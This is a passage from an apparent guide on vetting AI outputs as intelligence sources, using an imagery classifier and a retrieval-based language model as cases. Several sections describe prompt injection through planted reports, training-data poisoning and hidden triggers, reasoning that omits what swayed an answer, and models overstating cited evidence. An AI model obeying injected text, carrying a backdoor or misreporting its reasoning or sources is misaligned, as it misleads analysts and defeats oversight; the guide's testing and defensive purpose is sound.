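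Missed documents have little effect on the statement that the institute bought fermentation equipment, because one good report can establish it. But a statement such as "no reporting indicates that the institute bought centrifuges" depends heavily on how complete the search was. The model that did the search is therefore part of the method, and the product should name the collections it searched.

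The tools also exaggerated how relevant the articles were. Given all 102 articles, three tools correctly picked out the 18 that discussed the plume substantively, but they also put 40 to 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions in that class. An analyst who counted hits without reading them would think there was far more reporting on a subject than there is.

### Tracing Output B

Output B has no citations, so the analyst has to work backward from the generated sentence through the prompt and the retrieval step to the report collection.

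The collection of reports that the model searches limits what it could have found. The analyst needs to know whose reports are in the collection, how recent they are, and whether anyone removes recalled reports. Removal depends on someone issuing a recall, and Defense HUMINT never recalled the reports from the fabricator who described Iraq's mobile laboratories.

In the retrieval step, software selects passages that seem relevant to the question and passes them to the model. An analyst with a log of the selected passages should also read the full reports they came from, since a passage can leave out a qualification made one paragraph earlier.

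The prompt contains the analyst's question and often standing instructions that the system's developers wrote and the analyst never sees. The wording matters because it can contain assumptions. An analyst who asks "What fermentation equipment did the institute buy?" instead of "Did the institute buy any fermentation equipment?" has assumed a purchase. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, observed that when a question presupposes a choice between two options, a model may leave out important qualifications to justify its choice.

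Errors can also enter when a model combines documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems, in which separate AI components search, take notes and write a cited report. Extracts from a single document were among the most reliable material. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, about 4 percent of them had lost necessary context. When AI-Q's researcher component wrote notes from several documents, 71 percent of the sentences sampled had a factual or citation error. In some cases one component invented a claim and later ones passed it on unchanged. The automated checker agreed with human reviewers on 76 percent of 50 test sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough that an analyst should read the extracts rather than rely on a system's notes.

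Often an analyst can trace only part of an answer to a source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbot answers mix material from cited pages, material from search results that the answer never cites, and claims that probably come from the model's training. Suppose the log for Output B contains a report that the institute bought steel tanks, but nothing about their purpose. The analyst can cite the report for the tanks, but the word "fermentation" came from the model, so the analyst should either leave it out or openly attribute it to the model.

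Without a log of the model's sources, the analyst can still cite any report that by itself supports the whole statement, whether or not the model used it. People looking for supporting reports tend to overlook contradictory ones, so the analyst should search just as hard for those. If neither search finds anything, the model is the only source.

### How often citations support the claims

Much of this work is necessary because analysts cannot trust the citations that many systems attach to their answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. An AI judge compared each claim with the page cited for it, and the researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. For the 11 commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent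 of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39 percent of the claims for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of the 11, and 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best.

More searching made the citations worse. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, got a much better result for the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. An automated checker found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of the claims. Most of those claims did not appear in the pages, and the pages either contradicted the rest or disagreed with each other about them. Human reviewers agreed with the checker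 on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the summary cited and accepted support in vaguer terms. Onweller and colleagues compared each claim only with the page cited for it. An intelligence endnote also ties a specific source to a specific statement, so their stricter test is closer to what a reader of finished intelligence would experience.

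Exact quotations don't always fully support the claims they are cited for. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that had to back clinical claims with verbatim quotes. The quotes from Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any in Onweller's test, at least partially supported 99.7 percent of its cited claims but fully supported only 37.8 percent.

A claim can also have real support but overstate it. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems, including GPT Sol 5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research, on four sets of questions. In every set, at least 22 percent of each system's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents justified. An AI judge scored the conclusions, and a human reviewer agreed with only 62 percent of its adverse scores, so this figure may be somewhat high. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2 percent of the pages it cited, and GPT Luna 5.6 had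 opened 19 percent. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, their shares of overstated conclusions fell by more than half.

Output B draws on a closed collection, not the web, but it may still make claims that the collection does not support. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), three models wrote forensic reports from a fixed set of evidence. The evidence supported 80 percent of Qwen's claims, 73 percent of Gemini's and 59 percent of Llama's. The sample was only six reports.

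### Tracing Output A

For Output A the chain runs from the image through the training labels, the model version, the threshold and the vendor to the analyst.

The image is the one link in the chain that the analyst can open immediately. They need to know who took it, when, and whether the vendor cropped or sharpened it. If an imagery specialist sees ventilation stacks and a double fence, the image is the source for those features, but it does not show that anyone is making biological agents inside the building. ODNI requires the product to explain a source's relevance if it would not be clear to a reader who opened the source. A reader who opened this image might see an ordinary industrial building, so the product has to explain that the claim about the building's function comes from the classifier.

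The classifier learned that function from labels. People tag example images so that a model can identify similar ones later, according to a Defense One (2024) article on NGA's labeling work. The vendor's labelers had to decide which of their examples were biological plants. Confirmed examples are probably scarce because undeclared plants are secret, and some labels may rest on old intelligence judgments. If a labeler had tagged Djerf al-Naddaf as a weapons site on Curveball's word, the classifier would have learned from Curveball's fabrication.

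An agency has some legal grounds for asking about training data. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum standards for documenting imputed, augmented or synthetic training data, including for models that agencies buy.

The analyst also needs the exact model version, the date of the run, and the threshold, which is the score above which the classifier flags a site. The threshold affects how selective the program looks. It flagged one site out of 5,000, but might have flagged 50 with a lower threshold. The analyst should ask who set the threshold and whether they changed it after seeing the results.

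The vendor's staff may have reviewed the flags, discarded some or rewritten the labels. A written description doesn't prove that a person looked at the site. In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), NGA's director explains that computer vision makes detections and "sometimes renders automatic findings and text." Someone at the agency then loaded the result into a database, where the label could have lost the word "possible." An analyst then chose this site to write about.

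The vendor withholds the training images, so analysts cannot trace the classifier's output back through the training labels. The output is then the most original source available for the claim that the site is a biological plant. It needs an endnote separate from the one for the image.

### What to save

ODNI's one-year rule for changeable sources does not list what the record of a model output should contain. The record should let another analyst see what the first one saw and, where possible, run the model again.

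| Save | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original image, its date and any processing | The full prompt, any standing instructions and the earlier conversation |
| Output | The location, label and score as the vendor delivered them | The complete answer, not only the sentence used |
| System | Vendor, model version, threshold and time of the run | Model version, settings and time of the run |
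| Evidence | Test results and anything disclosed about the labels | The passages retrieved, their report numbers and the date of the collection |
| Human changes | Any relabeling by the vendor or agency | Any edits to the sentence |
| Gaps | The vendor's refusals, in writing | A note that no retrieval log exists, if that is the case |

The analyst has to save all this at the time, especially under a contract that bars the provider from storing prompts. In a crisis, ODNI lets an agency release a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sourcing within 30 days. The agency may be able to get answers from a vendor in that time, but it can't recover a prompt that nobody saved.

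A year is also a short time to keep the record behind a serious claim. The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than four years after the first one arrived. An agency should keep the record for as long as anyone relies on the judgment, where its own rules allow.

### What to open before citing

Before citing a document that a model found, the analyst has to open it, find the passage and read enough of the surrounding text to catch any qualifications. The passage must support the whole sentence in the product, so a working link or a genuine quotation is not enough. In the test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, attributed a sentence to a published article that did not contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comments on the manuscript.

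For Output A, the analyst has to examine the image and any test results and documentation the vendor supplies. An imagery specialist should look at the image before learning the classifier's label, so that it does not influence what they see. If the specialist cannot identify the building's function, the analyst can still cite the output, but only as the result a particular model version produced on a particular date.

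## Testing a model that cannot be inspected

Citing one model version and one date does not show how often that version is right. A collection service would vet an informant to assess how often he is right. An agency can assess a model in the same way, but it has to rely on documents and experiments.

| Question | What a case officer checks | What an agency can check in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the informant held the job and attended the meetings | What data the model receives, and whether the answer changes when the relevant part is missing |
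| Record | How many of his earlier reports proved true | How often the model is right on cases whose answers the agency knows |
| Motive | Money, asylum, revenge | What the vendor gains from more flags, and who set the threshold and ran the tests |
| Hostile control | Whether another service directs him | Whether someone could have faked the input or altered the training data |

A model's track record is the easiest of these to test, because a model can run through thousands of trial cases in an afternoon. Hostile control is the hardest to test, as it is with human sources.

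### What developers' documents leave out

Many developers publish a model card, a short document about a model's intended use, training data and test results. For Output A, the analyst would want to know which countries and years the training images came from, what the labelers counted as a biological plant, and who chose the test sites. An overall accuracy figure is little use without these details. For example, if 2 in every 100 test sites were plants, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

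Developers often omit this kind of detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored large AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, so a developer can disclose far more than most do. The index covers makers of general-purpose models, and a small imagery vendor could be more or less transparent than they are.

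Even complete documentation describes tests that the vendor designed. The vendor has a reason to choose easy test sites, and may have tested the classifier on new pictures of the same places it was trained on. The contract may also show a motive to set a low threshold, since a vendor paid per flagged site earns more when more sites are flagged.

### Trials with known answers

In a known-answer trial, the agency collects cases in which it has already established the truth, fixes the threshold, runs the model and counts the mistakes. For a classifier, the trial measures the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent sites that the classifier flags, and the detection rate, which is the share of real plants that it flags. The innocent sites could be breweries, vaccine factories and feed mills that inspectors have visited.

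The trial for the language model behind Output B consists of questions about the report collection. Some should have answers in the collection, and the analyst should know which report contains each one. Others should have no answer there, because a system that finds every real purchase may also generate purchases that never happened. A useful one is a question about equipment bought by an institute that does not exist. If the model lists equipment for it, the model's statement about the real institute deserves little weight without a supporting report.

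The cases should also be new to the model, which could otherwise score well by reproducing answers from its training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology that grades models on exclusive data for a similar reason. Intelligence agencies have plenty of unpublished material they could use in the same way.

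A model can be accurate on average and still do poorly on the kind of case the analyst is writing about. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of image classifiers that identify the function of buildings and land from satellite pictures, which is close to the task in Output A. The classifiers were trained on older images and tested on images from 2016 onward. They were right 53 percent of the time overall but only 32 percent of the time in Africa, the worst region. Current classifiers are probably more accurate, but an agency still has to check whether a classifier that works in Europe also works where the flagged site is.

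If the flagged site is a walled compound in a dry country, photographed in winter, most of the trial cases should be similar compounds. This makes the trial more relevant but makes it harder to find enough cases.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agency runs the classifier on 60 sites it knows to be innocent and gets no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result on 60 independent sites is (1 − *p*)^60. A classifier that wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites would therefore still have a 0.95^60 chance of passing the trial, which is about 4.6 percent, or one trial in 22.

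When a trial produces no false alarms, statisticians usually report the false-alarm rate at which that result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring, and call it the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates it. For 60 clean sites the bound is just under 5 percent, a rate that would produce about 250 false flags across 5,000 sites.

| Innocent sites tested, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | False flags in 5,000 innocent sites at that rate |
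|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | About 250 |
| 150 | About 2% | About 100 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 50 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 5 |

If there is a single false alarm, the agency would need 236 sites, instead of about 150, to keep the bound at 2 percent. It should also set the number of sites before it starts, because a tester who adds sites until the result looks good will get a bound that is too low.

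The calculation is also valid only if the sites are independent. Sixty pictures of six breweries are closer to six cases than to sixty, and no false alarms in six cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 39 percent. The effective sample is also smaller when only some of the sites resemble the flagged one. If ten of the 60 sites are breweries, the upper bound for breweries is about 26 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the whole sample.

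The vendor's own run could serve as a much larger trial, since the classifier flagged one site out of 5,000 and nearly all of the 5,000 are presumably innocent. If the vendor fixed the threshold in advance and passed on every flag, the false-positive rate on those sites is probably below about 0.1 percent, a much tighter bound than 60 test sites can provide. But the vendor's staff may have discarded other flags or raised the threshold until only one site remained, so the analyst should ask for all 5,000 scores. Even a very low rate would not show that this flag is right, because a classifier that wrongly flags one innocent site in 5,000 would produce about one false flag on average in a run of this size.

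The detection rate is harder to measure because agencies know of so few undeclared biological weapons plants. If the agency has five confirmed examples and the classifier flags all five, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent, the classifier would have to flag all of 29 confirmed plants, and there may not be that many with usable images.

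The confirmed plants are also a poor sample. Some are decades old, such as Iraq's Al Hakam, which the government passed off as an animal feed factory. The vendor may have trained the classifier on the famous ones. And all of them have already been found, so the classifier's detection rate is probably higher on them than on plants that nobody has found.

Engineers could generate artificial images to enlarge the sample, but testing on those would measure whether the classifier recognizes the engineers' idea of a weapons plant. The CIA made a similar mistake when it treated drawings of Curveball's trucks as evidence that the trucks existed. Declared vaccine factories are better substitutes because they are real, but they show only whether the classifier can recognize biological production, which is legal. The agency will usually have to accept a wide range for the detection rate, and any probability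 an analyst later calculates from the test results will be uncertain for the same reason.

### Repeating and rewording the question

An analyst can test Output B without the developer's help by asking the same question repeatedly. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the fermentation equipment appears in only six of 20 answers, the model probably isn't drawing on a clear report. If it appears in all 20, the analyst has learned less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

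A classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time, so repeating the query is usually pointless. The equivalent test is to submit other images of the site, taken on different days or by a different satellite.

Rewording a question can reveal contradictions that repeating it would miss. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this pattern in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

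For Output B, the analyst might ask which institutes bought fermentation equipment, what this institute bought, and whether any report says that the purchase was never completed. They should also ask once without mentioning biological weapons. If the purchase appears only when the prompt mentions them, the output may reflect the analyst's own hypothesis.

### Changing the input

Small changes to an input can show what a result depends on. For example, a classifier that identifies a building by its structure should give about the same score if someone rotates the image slightly or crops out the edge of a field. If the score falls from 0.94 to 0.40, the original score was fragile, and the analyst should hesitate to use it.

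Other changes should make a large difference to the score. If the agency covers the suspected production building in the image and the score stays at 0.94, the classifier must be responding to something else, perhaps the fence or the surrounding desert. This tests access, meaning whether the score depends on the building that the claim is about. The agency should also cover an equally large patch of empty ground for comparison, because a blank rectangle is unusual and might lower the score wherever it is.

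The agency can test Output B by copying the collection and removing the report that seems to support the answer. If the model still describes the purchase, another report or its training may be the source. The tester can also change the buyer's name in the copied report. If the original institute's name still appears, the answer did not come from that report alone. These tests need a copy that no analyst uses for real work, because the altered report could otherwise end up in finished intelligence.

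A result can pass all these tests and still be false. For example, a classifier can respond consistently to the production building but be unable to tell a brewery from a weapons plant. However, the tests take much less work than a large trial, and they examine the output the analyst wants to cite.

### Spoofed inputs and tampered training data

An adversary can deceive a model without touching it, by building a decoy plant or disguising a real one. To check for this, the agency can compare images from satellites with different owners, look at older images of the site, and use other kinds of sensor. For example, if a thermal sensor shows that a brewery gives off no heat in the brewing season, the agency has reason to look more closely. The agency should also verify that the vendor's file matches the satellite operator's original, since someone could have altered it before it reached the agency.

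Planted reports are the corresponding danger for Output B. They can contain false information, as Curveball's did, or text that a language model may treat as an instruction, such as an order to ignore reports from a certain source. The agency can test for this by inserting harmless examples into a copy of its collection and checking whether the model's answers change.

Tampering with training data is much harder to detect because the altered model can perform normally in trials. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that worked well on ordinary pictures but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. A weapons program that knew of such a trigger could paint it on a roof. Testing the model on 60 sites, or even 6,000, would not reveal the tampering unless one of them had that mark.

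Corrupting a language model may not take much access. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in both a small model and one about 20 times larger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A subtler effect, such as hiding one institute's purchases, might need more documents. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards.

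No practical test can rule out a hidden trigger. The agency can ask where the training data came from, who could change it and whether the vendor checked it, and it can hire specialists to attack the model. For a very important site, it can also avoid depending on the model by looking for evidence that the model has not processed.

### What a model's explanation is worth

Asking an informant how he knows something is a basic part of vetting. A language model will also answer that question, and many current models write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning is useful if it contains facts the analyst can check, but it is much less reliable as an account of why the model gave its answer.

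In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers knew the cause and could check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so an analyst should not take a long explanation as a sign that nothing was left out.

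This is the same Claude model that almost never contradicted itself in the test by Arcuschin and colleagues. The results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions across thousands of ordinary question pairs, most of which contained nothing to mislead the model. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where something had swayed the answer. Together, the studies suggest that a good model's reasoning is often consistent but is a poor guide to whether an outside influence affected its answer, which is what concerns an analyst vetting a source. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for current ones.

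Researchers have also compared models' explanations with their internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described a different method, carrying the one as taught in school.

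Such tracing has severe limits as a way to find the basis of an opaque output. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also needs access to the model's internal settings, which a vendor like the one behind Output A does not provide.

Instead of a written explanation, a classifier's vendor may send a heat map coloring the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced classifiers' learned settings with random ones. Some popular mapping methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the classifiers had learned.

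An explanation is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the vendor's heat map highlights the ventilation stacks, an imagery specialist can confirm that the stacks exist, and a tester can cover them in the image and see whether the score falls. If a language model attributes its answer to a shipping record, the analyst can read the record, then remove it from a copy of the collection and see whether the answer changes. An explanation that passes these tests deserves some trust, mostly because of the test results.

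### Who has to do the testing

Curveball went unvetted partly because the service that passed on his reports considered itself a conduit. US rules now explicitly require agencies to test AI, though they leave it somewhat unclear who should do the testing in a case like Output A.

Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code imposes the strongest duties. PolicyRisk's *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies* reproduces the section with amendments from December 2025. The Director of National Intelligence must set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including those that agencies buy. The guidelines must cover continuous monitoring, performance goals that an agency can enforce by contract, audits, and the conditions for testing models against attack. The director must also set documentation requirements for products from outside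 companies.

The 2025 amendments address the problem of Output A more directly. They require the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the director chooses, to set testing standards, in proportion to risk, for common uses, including object detection and object recognition. The community must also have standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. A related provision requires each agency head to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, whether the agency built it or bought it.

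ICD 505, an ODNI directive, requires each agency to have a process for approving an AI system for a given use and confirming that the system suits that use. Approval for one use, such as sorting photographs, would not cover another, such as searching for weapons plants. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. Staff need approval from their agency's chief AI officer before using malicious techniques against its AI, even in a test, so an analyst who wants to test a system with planted reports should ask first.

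The directive does not apply when an agency tests a potential vendor's product to decide whether to buy it, although the statute partly fills that gap. The directive's testing duties are also less clear when a vendor keeps the classifier and sells only the results. The directive covers AI used on an agency's behalf, which probably includes Output A, but an agency could argue that the vendor's program is not its own. Exempting these models from testing would be bad, because they are the ones the agency knows least about.

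The statute is still in force. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal it, and the White House's June 2026 memorandum preserves agencies' statutory authority. ICD 505's position is weaker because its risk framework and impact assessments rest on the 2024 memorandum, which the new one rescinded. But the directive's duties to approve, audit and test AI don't depend on the 2024 memorandum, and ODNI still listed the directive after the June 2026 memorandum came out. Agencies should therefore treat those duties as binding until someone with authority withdraws them.

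The White House also ordered replacements: a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, due in early September 2026, and standardized testing methods, due for review in early October. No public version of either is known. The memorandum allows classified methods and requires publication only where appropriate, so the final version may never be public.

For imagery, NGA runs a program called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). It began as a pilot in 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency wanted to set a government standard for judging whether computer vision models are robust and reliable. In 2026 NGA opened a campaign for companies, with a 90-day process for validating their algorithms, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the campaign was to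 run through July 21 and that NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself.

Accreditation would justify more confidence in Output A, but it would not establish that the flag is right. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a program's "model development and test procedures." A vendor with excellent procedures can still have a classifier that confuses breweries with weapons plants, because so few confirmed plants exist to test it on. An analyst should find out which version NGA accredited and for what kind of object, because accreditation for finding aircraft is little evidence that a model can identify biological weapons plants.

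None of these rules requires the analyst to run a 150-site trial, and expecting that would be unreasonable. The agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI from adoption to retirement, so it makes sense for that office to be responsible for the general trials. The analyst is better placed to check the particular output by rewording the question, finding similar cases and looking for disguise. Before the agency publishes, a named official should confirm who did each part. If nobody can say who did the testing, the agency should assume that it did not happen.

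### When a vendor or partner refuses

Vendors often refuse access because they want to protect their designs. The agency can offer a test that reveals nothing about the design, in which it sends images with known answers and receives only the scores. If possible, it should mix these images into ordinary orders so that the vendor cannot give them special treatment. Volkswagen did this with emissions tests by programming its cars to detect them and pollute less while being tested.

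The selection of test images sent to the vendor could reveal which sites the agency considers weapons plants. The agency can reduce this risk by mixing the sensitive sites with hundreds of ordinary ones, or avoid it by having the vendor install the classifier in a secure government facility. An outside laboratory that both sides trust could also run the trial and report only the error counts.

The vendor's run on 5,000 sites may already contain a usable trial. If the agency knows from other evidence that 300 of the sites are innocent, it needs only the scores for those 300. These would reveal very little about the model's design, so if the vendor refuses to share them, the analyst may reasonably suspect that they show the model performing poorly.

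Agencies can obtain testing rights more easily before signing a contract than afterward. According to PolicyRisk's text of the December 2025 law, the intelligence community's chief information officer must supply model contract terms that address data rights and reduce dependence on proprietary information. The White House's memorandum also gives agencies leverage over vendors. It calls for testing of the AI that agencies adopt and directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. One refused test would hardly count as repeated conduct, but a vendor that blocked every test might risk losing its contract.

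An agency has less leverage over a foreign service that shares a model's results as a favor. It can still ask the partner to run a set of test cases or to answer written questions about the training data and earlier errors, much as the BND accepted written questions about Curveball. The answers are useful, though the partner may not have tested the model either.

If every request fails, the agency can use the output to decide where to look. It can order new images of the site, ask its informants about the building, or search trade records for the equipment such a plant would need. The analyst can then base a judgment on what the agency finds. If the agency finds nothing and the matter is too urgent to wait, the analyst may have to report an untested result, but should not describe the vendor's reputation or the score of 0.94 as a test.

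## Grading the output and checking its corroboration

An agency that has tested a model, or knows that nobody has, needs a compact way to tell its analysts. Many Western services already use such a shorthand for informants. It is called the Admiralty code or the NATO system, because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War and NATO later adopted it. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a digit for the credibility of its information. ICD 206 does not require these grades, but a source descriptor has to convey much the same information.

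The wording below comes from a ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine on intelligence procedures.

| Reliability of the source | Letter | Credibility of the information | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely reliable | A | Completely credible | 1 |
| Usually reliable | B | Probably true | 2 |
| Fairly reliable | C | Possibly true | 3 |
| Not usually reliable | D | Doubtful | 4 |
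| Unreliable | E | Improbable | 5 |
| Reliability cannot be judged | F | Truth cannot be judged | 6 |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. NATO wants evaluators to choose the letter and the digit independently, so that trust in a source doesn't make an unlikely story look better. The 2002 estimate used the single word "credible" for Curveball, whereas a grade such as F3 would have recorded separately that nobody had vetted him and that his story was plausible.

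The label for the top digit, 1, has changed. In the US Army's 1971 manual, it was "confirmed by other sources," and NATO's 2003 standard still required the confirmation to come from a different source. The newer label doesn't mention confirmation, although that remains the main reason to give a 1.

### How officers and analysts use the scale

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that soldiers gave to reports during an Army field exercise. Samet (1975) summarizes their findings in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Of the grades given, 74 percent were B2, and 87 percent were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades of officers on an intelligence course with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school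 on roughly one letter in seven and about half of the digits, and giving them a flow chart for the decision did not help.

Perhaps most of the reports in the exercise were decent and came from decent sources. But Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, think B2 is popular because it presents information as valuable without making the evaluator look overconfident.

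Samet studied what the grades meant to the people who read them. His subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scale before. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. They had one report naming each camp, with grades such as A3 and C1, and had to choose between the reports. They chose the report with the better digit 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

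The captains also estimated the chance that a report with a given grade was true, averaging 81 percent for a B2, 75 percent for an E1 and 38 percent for an A5. Their version of the scale still defined 1 as confirmed by other sources, so they were willing to believe a report from an unreliable source if they thought another source had confirmed it. False corroboration is therefore dangerous, because it can outweigh an accurate warning about the source.

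The captains' individual answers varied widely around these averages. "Fairly reliable" meant 40 percent to one captain and 80 percent to another. Most captains also didn't treat the letter and the digit as separate. When Samet gave them one half of a grade and asked about the other, 27 of the 37 expected the two to match. He considered this reasonable, since an analyst who knows nothing else about a report can only go by the source's record.

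Irwin and Mandel argue that scales of this kind hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it. They propose that evaluators give a numerical probability, work more closely with the people who collected the information, and revise the grade as new information arrives. They make the same criticism of several countries' standards in the 2020 report of SAS-114, a NATO research group that Mandel led.

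Later experiments have weakened one argument against the scale. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported that analysts were less consistent with themselves when the letter and digit conflicted, as they do in A5. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, tested this on 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people from outside intelligence. Participants rated the quality of information carrying various grades and later repeated most of the ratings. Their answers were no less consistent for conflicting grades than for matching ones. The 2023 result seems to have come largely from how that study scored consistency.

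But Kelly and colleagues also found that how analysts interpret a grade depends on the question they are asked. The analysts rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the information was, but E1 above A5 when asked how likely it was to be accurate.

The scale has a reasonable defense. Of Samet's 37 captains, 31 blamed its problems on officers who used it badly, not on the scale itself. The captains also largely agreed on the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two captains (1 would be perfect agreement). A two-character grade is easy to translate and hard to water down, whereas the warnings about Curveball became milder as they moved up the CIA. The grades F and 6 let an evaluator admit ignorance. Numerical probabilities are better only if evaluators can supply accurate ones, which even Samet, who favored numbers, expected to be very difficult.

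Readers therefore agree on which of two grades is better but not on how much better. This is hard to fix for an informant, but an agency can print a model's test results beside its letter grade.

### Grading a model by task

NATO already treats instruments differently from people. When a sensor produced the information, the evaluator should consider that sensor system's known accuracy. This rule suits a model better than the rules for informants do. However, a classifier trained mostly on European buildings may fail in Africa, whereas a radar set works in much the same way over any country.

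A single letter can't describe a system like that. Samet suggested rating a source's reliability separately for each category of information it supplies. An informant might be excellent on army postings and poor on missiles. For a model, the categories are tasks, and an agency could keep a short list of them. Below are invented figures for the language model behind Output B.

| Task | Letter | Result to print beside the letter |
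|---|---|---|
| Find reports about a named institute | B | Found 78 of 100 known reports |
| Recognize that no report mentions a purchase | D | Correct on 16 of 40 questions |
| Summarize reports written in Korean | F | No test |

No official table converts test results into letters. The letters here follow the average probabilities that Samet's captains gave to each label on its own: about 73 percent for "usually reliable," 57 percent for "fairly reliable" and 36 percent for "not usually reliable." An agency could choose other cut-offs, but it should set them before testing, or people will be tempted to move them. Averaging the two tested tasks into one letter would give the model a C, which describes neither task.

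The analyst should look up the task that produced the sentence. Output B is a statement that a purchase took place, so the D grade is more relevant than the B grade. If the analyst can cite a report instead, neither grade matters much.

An untested model should be graded F. Even a C, which may look neutral to evaluators, is a claim about a record that the model doesn't have. But people read F as a bad mark. The captains who linked the two halves of the grade thought that a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to be "improbable" as "confirmed," although an F is not evidence either way. An analyst should therefore write out what F means, for example "not tested on Korean reports."

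Samet also complained that F makes it easy for evaluators to avoid difficult cases. An office that never tests its models could grade all of them F and be technically correct. The entry should therefore also record whether anyone has asked for a test and who, if anyone, refused it.

### How often a flag is right

Classifiers that search for rare things raise a further problem, because the share of their flags that are correct depends on how rare the thing is. Suppose that 10 of the 5,000 sites in the vendor's run really are undeclared biological plants, a base rate of 0.2 percent. Suppose also that trials have shown a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

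The classifier will flag 9 of the 10 real plants. It will also flag 2 percent of the 4,990 innocent sites, or about 100. Only 9 of the about 109 flagged sites are real plants, so a flagged site picked at random has about an 8 percent chance of being one.

This can be true even if every flagged site has a score of 0.94. An analyst who mistakes the score for a probability will write "very likely" where ICD 203's scale calls for "very unlikely."

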